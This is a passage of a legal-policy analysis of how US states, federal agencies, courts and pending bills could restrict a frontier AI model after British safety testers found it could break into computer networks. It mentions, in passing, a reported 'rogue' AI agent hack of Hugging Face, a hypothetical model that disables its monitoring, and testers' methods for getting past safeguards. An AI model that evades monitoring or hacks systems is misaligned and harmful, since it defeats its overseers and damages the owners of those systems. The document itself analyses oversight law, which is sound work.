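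New York's law is more flexible because its new office can write rules to implement the Act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that serve safety and transparency. The office could require developers to report any government tester's serious findings within 72 hours. A developer might object that the legislature had already decided which events are reportable, but the office could fairly argue that the wording allows the rule. Such a rule would fill the main gap in all three laws, at least for models that someone develops, deploys or operates in New York.

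### Passing reports to Washington or London

All three states can share incident reports with federal agencies, but none has to. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Illinois has nearly the same rule. CAISI might therefore learn about an incident from California officials before it hears from the developer.

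The California and Illinois lists of who may receive reports don't include foreign governments. New York lets its office send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion and doesn't define the phrase. It could include the UK's AISI, although a cautious state lawyer would probably ask the federal government first. In California and Illinois, it would be safer to share reports with the UK through a federal agency, which would have to follow its own rules on trade secrets.

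The reports are exempt from state public records laws, and each state will publish only anonymised summaries. California's first summary is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by 1 January 2029.

### Whether a state can stop a release

None of the three laws lets an official block a model. New York's comes closest to requiring a licence. It bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless the developer has a current disclosure statement on file and pays its share of the office's costs. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the Act doesn't let the office reject one because the model is dangerous. A developer that never files can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million.

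California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and a milder bill, SB 53, followed.

A state attorney general could still use general law to ask a judge to stop a release. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a court can issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in one. In version A, the attorney general could argue that the developer was about to break its published framework and ask for a temporary order before day 10. Unlike an order under export control law, this order would need no foreign element. It could also protect Americans, and because many leading developers are headquartered in California, it might in practice delay the model everywhere.

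No court has yet stopped a frontier model this way, and the developer would have good arguments against it. It would argue that the legislature considered banning dangerous releases but required only transparency, and that one state's judge should not decide what people in the other 49 can use. A narrow order, such as one keeping the model from the public until the developer completes the safeguard review it promised in its framework, would be easier to defend than an open-ended ban. Once the weights are public, as in version C, an injunction against the developer would come too late.

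California is now testing some of these older laws against OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. The state accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law by running dangerous models in a flawed test environment, and wants civil penalties and changes to its business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). According to Boone, Bonta also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, an old legal claim against activities that endanger the community, and wants the company to give up any profits from it. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

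Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53. Its absence would fit the narrow definition of an incident, although a violation of SB 53 can also be an "unlawful" practice under the broader statute. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the hack. A prosecutor can ask for an emergency order much sooner but would need the evidence ready, and a detailed AISI report would help.

On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The RAISE Act gives private parties such as these groups no right to sue, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

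### The federal challenge to state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to National Law Review's *Trump Signs Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (2025). The order also calls for a review of state laws and uses federal funding to put pressure on states. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* notes that they could lose access to some of this funding, including money from a large programme for building broadband networks.

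The order didn't cancel any state law. Under the Constitution, federal law displaces conflicting state law, which is called preemption. But that requires a statute, a treaty or an agency rule made under a statute, and a president's policy preference isn't enough. Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute. Courts also find preemption where a company can't obey both laws at once, where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or where Congress has taken over the whole subject. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, so the Justice Department has few grounds for arguing that state laws on the subject are preempted.

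SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If the federal government creates an equivalent reporting duty, California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers comply with that instead. A conflict could still arise if the US government had classified the details of AISI's finding. Federal law would then prevail on that point, and the developer couldn't lawfully include those details in a report to California.

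The task force could also argue that a state may not unduly burden commerce between states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), however, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though almost all of the pork came from elsewhere. The ruling makes it hard to challenge SB 53 just because it affects companies nationwide.

The other argument, based on free speech, is more promising. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two of the state's disclosure laws at an early stage. One required social media companies to report how they handle content such as hate speech, and the other required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children. The court thought both laws probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same objection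 to publishing its views on catastrophic risk under SB 53. The law's incident reporting duty would probably be easier to defend, because a confidential report that a model disabled its monitoring is much closer to a plain statement of fact.

The coverage cited here reports no lawsuit by the task force against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025, but over a different law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". That objection would be weaker against SB 53, which keeps incident reports confidential and lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

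Congress could decide by statute whether states may regulate AI development. A bipartisan House draft bill would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

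## Whether an order would survive in court

A carefully drafted export order against a dangerous model would probably survive a legal challenge, at least in Washington, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most ordinary court review. The developer's better arguments are constitutional, about free speech and fair procedure. No court has ruled on an order like the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. One of the company's customers sued over the letter, but the government withdrew it a week later and the customer dropped the case.

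### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software, built on Anthropic's models, that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the letter covered them. On 23 June Legion sued the government in the federal district court in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside, planned to seek a temporary block, and described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

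According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, and that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud.

Anyone who sues in federal court has to show that the defendant caused them a concrete injury that a ruling could fix. Lutnick had sent his letter to Anthropic, not Legion, so the government could have argued that Legion's supplier, not the government, caused its injury. Legion anticipated this in its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, which said Anthropic "took no independent action" and only obeyed the government under threat. That seems a good answer, especially for the Canadian developers. A developer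 that received a letter itself would have no trouble showing that the government caused its injury.

The next obstacle was that federal courts decide only live disputes. The U.S. government (2026) stated the rule in a brief in an unrelated case, writing that a lawsuit is moot once the challengers have received "the precise relief" they requested. On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, which was most of what Legion wanted. Legion dropped its suit in July, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on any of its claims.

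Legion might have been able to continue its case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and argued that this ended his lawsuit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. In the unrelated case over a cancelled federal fund, the judge worried that the fund could return in another form, according to Law360's *Judge Questions Whether 'Lawfare' Fund Fight Is Really Moot*. But a small company that has its tools back has little reason to pay for a test case.

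### Why a developer may prefer to negotiate

Anthropic did not join Legion's suit. When asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon in two courts over its supply-chain designation, so it was willing to litigate when it saw no better option.

Talks got both models back online within three weeks. By contrast, the D.C. Circuit fast-tracked Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon and still took 200 days from filing to judgment, and Anthropic lost. A frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in that time. If a developer kept serving foreign customers while it waited for a ruling, its executives would risk prison if it lost.

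A large developer also has reason to settle, because it has a continuing relationship with the government to protect. Just Security argues that the leading companies stand to gain more from influencing officials' discretion than from comprehensive federal rules, as long as they are confident of their access. The government has reason to settle too, because losing in court would weaken its threats against every other developer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce". The legal questions remain open for the next company that receives a letter.

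### What a court can review

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A judge can then set the decision aside if it is arbitrary, if the agency's file doesn't support it, or if the agency skipped a required procedure. A company can't bring this kind of challenge under ECRA, because the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from the APA's rules on both procedure and court review. The exemption's two exceptions concern penalties, so a company that ignored a letter would get a formal hearing before BIS could fine it, but it could not ask a judge to strike down the letter as unreasonable.

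The company could still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The second argument, called an *ultra vires* claim, is very hard to win. The leading export case is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in that case and its September 2026 decision against Anthropic.

Changji ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the United States says the government uses forced labour. Commerce put the company on its Entity List, which generally bars companies from receiving American exports. ECRA requires Commerce to list foreigners who threaten the United States in certain ways, such as through weapons or terrorism. That part of the Act doesn't mention human rights, so Changji argued that Commerce could not list the company for forced labour.

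The court upheld the refusal to block the listing. It said a challenger must show a plain violation of a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, and an ordinary mistake in reading the law is not enough. It compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds. The Supreme Court described *ultra vires* review the same way in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

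Several parts of the *Changji* opinion would help the government defend an order about an AI model:

- **The catch-all power.** ECRA lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act, unless some other law prohibits it. The Act's purposes include preventing the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a model that breaks into networks fits them well.
- **Breaches of regulations.** The court doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* when it breaks its own rules. On this view, a judge might have no power to correct the mismatch between the June letter's worldwide scope and the military intelligence rule behind it.
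- **Pending bills.** Changji pointed to a bill that would have added human rights to the listing provision, and the court gave the bill no weight. A developer that cites the Remote Access Security Act as evidence that BIS lacks power over hosted models should expect the same answer.

The developer would therefore do best to rely on the statute itself. ECRA has its own definition of "export", and ordinary use of a hosted model probably falls outside it, as it does under BIS's regulations. The government would reply that the definition uses the word "includes", which leaves room for other cases. The developer could also object that its model had not gone through the identification process in section 4817, and the government would respond by citing the catch-all power. The developer has the better reading on both points, but might still lose under *Changji*.

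Some *ultra vires* claims do succeed. The Postal Service is also exempt from the APA, but the D.C. Circuit still makes it obey its statute, according to Notice &amp; Comment, a blog on administrative law. In 2022 the court revived a claim by postal supervisors because Congress had given the Postal Service explicit instructions on pay. A developer needs to find an equally explicit instruction in ECRA.

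A developer in San Francisco could also sue in California, where *Changji* is not binding. But the federal appeals court there held in 1992 that the same two kinds of claim survived under an earlier export statute. The Supreme Court's strict view also applies nationwide.

### Loper Bright and the reach of the statute

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. This seems very favorable to a developer, because much of the dispute is about the meaning of "export".

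The government has a strong reply. *Loper Bright* rests on section 706 of the APA, which tells courts to decide all relevant questions of law, and ECRA is exempt from that section. The developer can answer that the Court also relied on a much older principle, that judges say what the law is, and that *Changji* is out of date because the court there defined its test by comparison with the rule that *Loper Bright* abolished. But the court in *Changji* described *ultra vires* review as stricter than that rule, and the Supreme Court was still using a strict test a year after *Loper Bright*. *Loper Bright* therefore probably helps a developer only a little in a direct challenge to a letter.

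Whether the developer had exported anything would matter more if it defied the letter and the government prosecuted. The court would then have to decide that question, and judges do not defer to prosecutors on the meaning of a criminal law. The developer would be in a much better legal position, but a sensible executive would not risk 20 years in prison for that advantage.

### Major questions and national security

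Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides something of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a plan to make power companies shift away from coal. Judges are suspicious when an agency finds a sweeping new power in an old provision, or when Congress has considered granting that power but has not done so.

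A developer could say that both apply here. Just Security called the breadth of the June order unprecedented, and Congress has been debating AI licensing and remote access without passing a law on either. The government would reply that ECRA expressly provides for letters that impose licence requirements, and that a temporary restriction on two models is not a new regulatory system.

The government would also argue that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued this in a separate 2025 opinion, reasoning that Congress usually means to give presidents broad discretion on national security. The Supreme Court has not settled the point. In the February 2026 tariff case, three justices applied the doctrine to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, even though that law deals with foreign affairs. Three others voted to strike down the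 tariffs without relying on the doctrine.

The doctrine also fits awkwardly with *ultra vires* review. A developer who relies on it would argue that Congress never clearly allowed the order, but the test under *Changji* is whether Congress clearly prohibited it. So the doctrine would probably not defeat a single letter backed by evidence about one model. It would be much more likely to defeat a standing rule that every frontier model needs BIS's approval before release. Mark and Scher conclude that such a scheme needs new legislation.

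### Whether a model is speech

A developer could still bring a First Amendment claim despite ECRA's exemption from the APA. The developer would first have to show that the order restricts speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They also think it protects text that people use a model to create, though the model has no free speech rights of its own.

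Their main authority is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student. The government told him he needed an export licence to publish it. A district court ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech, and a panel of the federal appeals court in California agreed in 1999. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other. Nobody reads the trillion numbers in a weights file that way, so Mark and Scher treat weights more like object code.

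The 1999 opinion is a weaker precedent than it looks for either side. The appeals court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before that happened. The judges expressly left open whether object code is protected, though Mark and Scher read the opinion as denying it protection.

There is a respectable case that the First Amendment protects model weights, even though people can't read them. It protects recorded songs, and people can't read those files either. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York treated both source code and object code as speech in a case about DVD-copying software. Researchers publish weights so that other researchers can study them, and a developer's choices about how its model answers questions resemble an editor's choices. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025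 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

The developer could also rely on its customers' right to receive information. That right is more useful against an order that cuts off Americans' access than against an export order, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. That ruling would not remove any right the developer itself has to speak to them.

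### Whether a release ban is a prior restraint

An order that stops speech in advance is a prior restraint, which courts dislike more than punishment afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish between two kinds. Classifying AI research and forbidding scientists to publish it would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher regard a requirement to get approval before releasing a model as an administrative prior restraint, which courts may allow if the procedure is fair.

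The standard for a fair procedure comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. The Supreme Court held that the censor must decide within a short deadline, that a judge must promptly review the decision, and that the censor bears the burden of justifying a ban.

Mark and Scher are optimistic that a licensing scheme could survive in court, but they mean a new law that Congress writes with safeguards. The June letter had almost none of those safeguards. It had no end date, BIS presumes it will deny a licence, and ECRA blocks ordinary court review. If *Freedman* applies to such a letter, it would probably not survive.

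The government would argue that *Freedman* doesn't apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system that applies regardless of what people say doesn't need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. The government would say that officials acting on AISI's report want to stop break-ins, whatever opinions the model expresses. If a judge accepted this, the government would still have to show that the order serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. It met that test in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when the Court unanimously upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. But Congress had passed that law specifically for TikTok, and it hasn't passed one for frontier models.

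Under this approach, the result depends on how narrow the order is and which version of the hypothetical applies. In version B, where the developer sells access online, a letter that requires working safeguards before foreign customers return would probably survive. A ban on all foreign use would be harder to justify if a better filter could solve the problem. The speech claim is strongest when a developer plans to publish weights for anyone to study, because the First Amendment protects publication most clearly. The government's practical case for acting early is also strongest then, because nobody can recall published weights. A judge would have to weigh these two points with very little precedent.

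A developer that has criticised the government can also argue that the order is retaliation, a First Amendment claim that doesn't depend on whether a model is speech. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that some would call the June order retaliation, though his own argument doesn't depend on it. AISI's finding would help the government because it provides a reason for the order unrelated to the developer's opinions. It would help much less if rival models did just as well on the same test and BIS took no action against them.

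### Fair procedure when the evidence is secret

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. For a company, this usually means notice, reasons and a chance to reply. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act quickly.

The government might first argue that the developer has lost nothing the Constitution protects, because the Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That argument is stronger in version A, where the developer has not yet sold anything, than in version B, where it has contracts and paying customers. Mark and Scher think due process is a minor problem for AI licensing, but they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

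The most useful precedent is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014). A Chinese-owned company had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area, and President Obama, citing national security, ordered it to sell them. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision. The D.C. Circuit held that the company could still bring a due process claim, and that the government should have told it about the official action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not have to reveal anything classified.

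The June letter looks weak by that standard because it gave Anthropic no details of the security concern and about 90 minutes to comply. The government could answer that it talked to the company for the next two weeks, and that courts let officials act first and hold a hearing afterwards in a real emergency. In 1974 the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico seize a yacht without warning its owner, partly because the owner could have sailed it away. Unpublished weights are much easier to move than a yacht, so officials have a good reason to give short notice if the developer is about to publish them. Their reason is weaker in version B, where the model has been on sale for months.

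The British AISI's report may be classified, confidential or neither, which complicates its use as evidence. If it is classified, a judge can read it in private and the developer may never see it. But in a 2012 case about an Islamic charity, the federal appeals court in California held that the Treasury should have reduced the unfairness of using secret evidence where it could, for example by giving the charity an unclassified summary. The court still upheld the Treasury's decision because a summary would not have changed the result.

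A report that is confidential but unclassified gets less protection from disclosure, since *Ralls* covers unclassified evidence without an exception for foreign sources. Most of the trade secrets in it would belong to the developer, so showing them to the developer would reveal nothing new. AISI may still want to hide its methods of getting past safeguards, in case the developer blocks those exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Officials could offer the success rates, the type of attack and a few examples, and let CAISI demonstrate the rest in a supervised session.

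### How much judges defer

Judges defer more to the government when it invokes national security, and this can matter more than the choice of legal argument. In *Changji*, the court added further deference on foreign policy and security to a test that already favoured the government. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war.

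The judges' questions at the May hearing also suggest that uncertainty about how AI works can favour the government. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that is true of every frontier model, so it isn't a reason to restrict one and not the others. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

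A court might defer less to an export order than to the Pentagon's choice of supplier. The military must be able to choose what it relies on in a war, whereas an export order stops a company from selling to willing civilians. Deference has limits even in procurement cases. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who ruled for Anthropic, accepted that the government deserves deference on security, but she also compared its claims with its conduct. According to her ruling, the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after calling the company a security risk, and told it "we are very close here". Days earlier, it had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the same technology.

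Lin could review that designation under the APA, while a judge could not review an export letter that way. But Lin also ruled for Anthropic on retaliation and due process, and those claims would be available against BIS. She rejected a separate claim that officials had acted *ultra vires*, which again shows how rarely such claims succeed.

### The file to build before signing

The official's best protection is a written record made before the order is issued. In the Pentagon case, the government wrote the only memorandum explaining its reasons after it had already taken two of the three actions the memorandum was meant to justify. The June letter followed a 24-hour scramble, according to Rasser, and BIS has not published the evaluation it says it relied on. Moloney (2025), writing about the Entity List, recommends that BIS give companies fact-based reasons and cite the specific parts of ECRA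 it relies on. The law does not require either for a letter, but both would make a letter easier to defend.

In the invented case, the file should contain:

1. **The test evidence.** This means AISI's report, the transcripts of the six break-ins, CAISI's own results and a note of which version of the model each body tested.
2. **A finding on each legal condition.** If BIS uses the military intelligence rule, the file needs evidence about who is likely to misuse the model, and an explanation of what the export is.
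3. **A comparison with rival models.** If others do as well on the same test, the official should explain why this one needs a licence or send letters to their developers too.
4. **The narrower options.** The official should say why a better filter, customer checks or a shorter list of countries would not be enough.
5. **An unclassified summary.** AISI and the British government should approve it in advance, so that the developer can have it with the letter. Classified material can go in an annex for the judge.
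6. **A chance to reply.** Two days would fit into version A. If even that is too long, the official should record why and offer a meeting within days of the order.
7. **A way out.** The letter should have an end date and name the test result that would lift it.

Someone who is not in a dispute with the company should write the memorandum, and an agency lawyer should check it against what other departments are doing. If the Pentagon is negotiating to buy the same model, the official needs to explain in the file why the model is safe for soldiers to use but too dangerous to export. The official should also assume a judge will read the emails and social media posts alongside the memorandum.

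## Bills that would let an agency stop a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act are proposals in Congress that would let the Commerce Department block a dangerous AI model for every user, including Americans. None had become law by 6 December 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could use a British finding as evidence for an emergency order, but wouldn't have to respond to it.

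### Where the bills stand

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with two more members from each party. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act, according to FAI, a Washington think tank. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face hack (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

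Trahan released a revised version in November. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a 4 December comparison of the three proposals.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and has not yet been formally introduced. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and the draft in early December. It is currently the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties.

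Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September he had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and said legislation was needed to make every company accept them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

Even bills that get through committee can stall. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

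| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private organisations with a government licence | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Standard | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Government safety standards, or an unacceptable danger | Approval before release, on criteria the comparison doesn't give |
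| Speed of a block | Immediate once the developer receives the order | Emergency orders, with no timetable in the comparison | Automatic until the regulator approves the model |
| Appeal | A hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | The sponsors promise due process | Not covered in the comparison |
| Start | Emergency orders at once, outside testing more than a year later | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Not covered in the comparison |
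| Stronger state laws | Overridden in the July text, allowed in the November version | Allowed | Allowed |

### How an emergency order would work under the FRONTIER Act

The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for casualties and property damage. It also counts help with building a cyber weapon, which California's definition does not list.

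The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. On a literal reading, the Secretary only has to show that the risk exists today, even if no attack is on its way. A developer would argue that this reading leaves "imminent" with almost no meaning, and a court might well agree.

An order would go through up to four stages:

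1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, and then issues the order. If the danger is too urgent, the Secretary can skip the notice but must explain why in writing.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to apply for one, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must prove that adequate evidence supports the order.
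3. **Final order.** The Secretary must make a written finding with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer applies for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. If the Secretary takes too long, the provisional order expires, and the Secretary can't issue another one on the same facts.

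The developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on some constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A model could therefore be off the market for more than six weeks based on preliminary evidence. A judge could strike down the final order if it was arbitrary, which is more judicial review than a company gets under export control law.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring 10 years in prison. The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, or lift it once the developer has put specified safeguards in place. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

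The bill would also make this procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may limit a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that reading. BIS could no longer use an is-informed letter for that purpose, and a developer could sue over one. The clause covers "any action", so it might also cover an informal request to delay a launch.

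That would protect companies from another episode like June's. As an odd side effect, though, officials who called the danger serious but short of catastrophic could still try export control law, which requires no hearing. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the officials' real reason for acting.

### What the SAFE and MONITOR bills would change

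The FRONTIER Act generally lets a developer release its model unless the Secretary intervenes. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three and say it sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July text, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safety practices are good enough. Somewhat smaller developers would need an audit of whether they follow their own safety framework.

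The SAFE AI Act would make CAISI a regulator. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

CAISI could also require companies to keep meaningful human oversight of AI development and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. According to the comparison, it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No current power over models is nearly that broad. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which might have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

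According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the emergency power would apply to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement promises due process but doesn't describe an appeal. It also mentions civil penalties and describes the bill as a minimum standard, so states could adopt stronger protections.

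The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. No agency has that authority today. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay off the market. According to the comparison, this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official, though today a developer can still legally refuse to wait.

### The British finding under each bill

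The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not bar the Secretary from relying on a foreign test, so in version A of the invented case, AISI's report could start the process ten days before the release. Suppose CAISI repeats the test in the first four days, the developer gets three days to fix its safeguards and fails, and the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 8. The order takes effect at once and can last until day 53. A final order signed on day 53 could last until day 143, more than four months after the planned release.

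The damage standard would be harder to meet. The model broke into one simulated company network, and the Secretary would need evidence that a similar attack could do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The White House put the total damage from NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in 2017, at about $10 billion. But the bill counts only damage to property, tangible or intangible, so lawyers would argue over how much lost business qualifies. The Secretary would have a much stronger case if CAISI also tested the model on a simulated power or hospital network.

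In version B, the same order could cut off both American and foreign customers, and the developer's nationality checks would make no difference. In version C, the Secretary could order the developer to take down the weights and stop releasing updates. The order would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted with the developer. It probably would not bind an unconnected person in the United States who had already downloaded the model. The bill would help most if the weights were about to be published, because it treats making a model available for copying as a release that the Secretary can stop.

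The Secretary would have no duty to respond to AISI. The July text lets any "member of the public" report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. AISI's finding probably wouldn't qualify as an incident anyway, because the bill's definition is close to California's.

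AISI might do better to contact the organisation that assesses the developer. If that organisation concludes that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider an order but doesn't have to issue one. The bill also lets these organisations hire subcontractors with specialised expertise. AISI has that expertise, but the text doesn't address whether a foreign government body could be hired as a subcontractor.

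The July text doesn't mention foreign testers or sharing evidence with allies. It restricts incident reports to personnel with a specific need to know, and lets state attorneys general sign up to receive them. An official would need permission under another law to send a report to the UK. AISI could read a final order, because the Secretary must publish it, though the technical details might be removed.

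The hearing could also make allies reluctant to let the Secretary use secret findings. The Secretary must show the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified or foreign material. The bill does allow a classified annex for Congress and redactions in published orders, so it would be hard to argue that it implies an exception here. If AISI's report were secret, Britain might refuse to let the Secretary use it, and CAISI would then have to reproduce the result.

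The SAFE AI Act would put American evaluators inside the company, where they could check a British finding on the actual model, probably within days. Under the MONITOR Act, AISI would only have to give the regulator a good reason to withhold approval temporarily, which is much easier than proving that a catastrophe is imminent. That would make MONITOR the most useful bill in version A. Neither the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions foreign testers, a duty to answer them, or sharing evidence with allies.

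Congress could fill these gaps with a short amendment to any of the bills. The amendment could require a written answer within, say, five days of a report of serious danger from an allied government's testers, let a hearing officer read secret evidence in private, and allow CAISI to send its own results to the ally.

### Other bills

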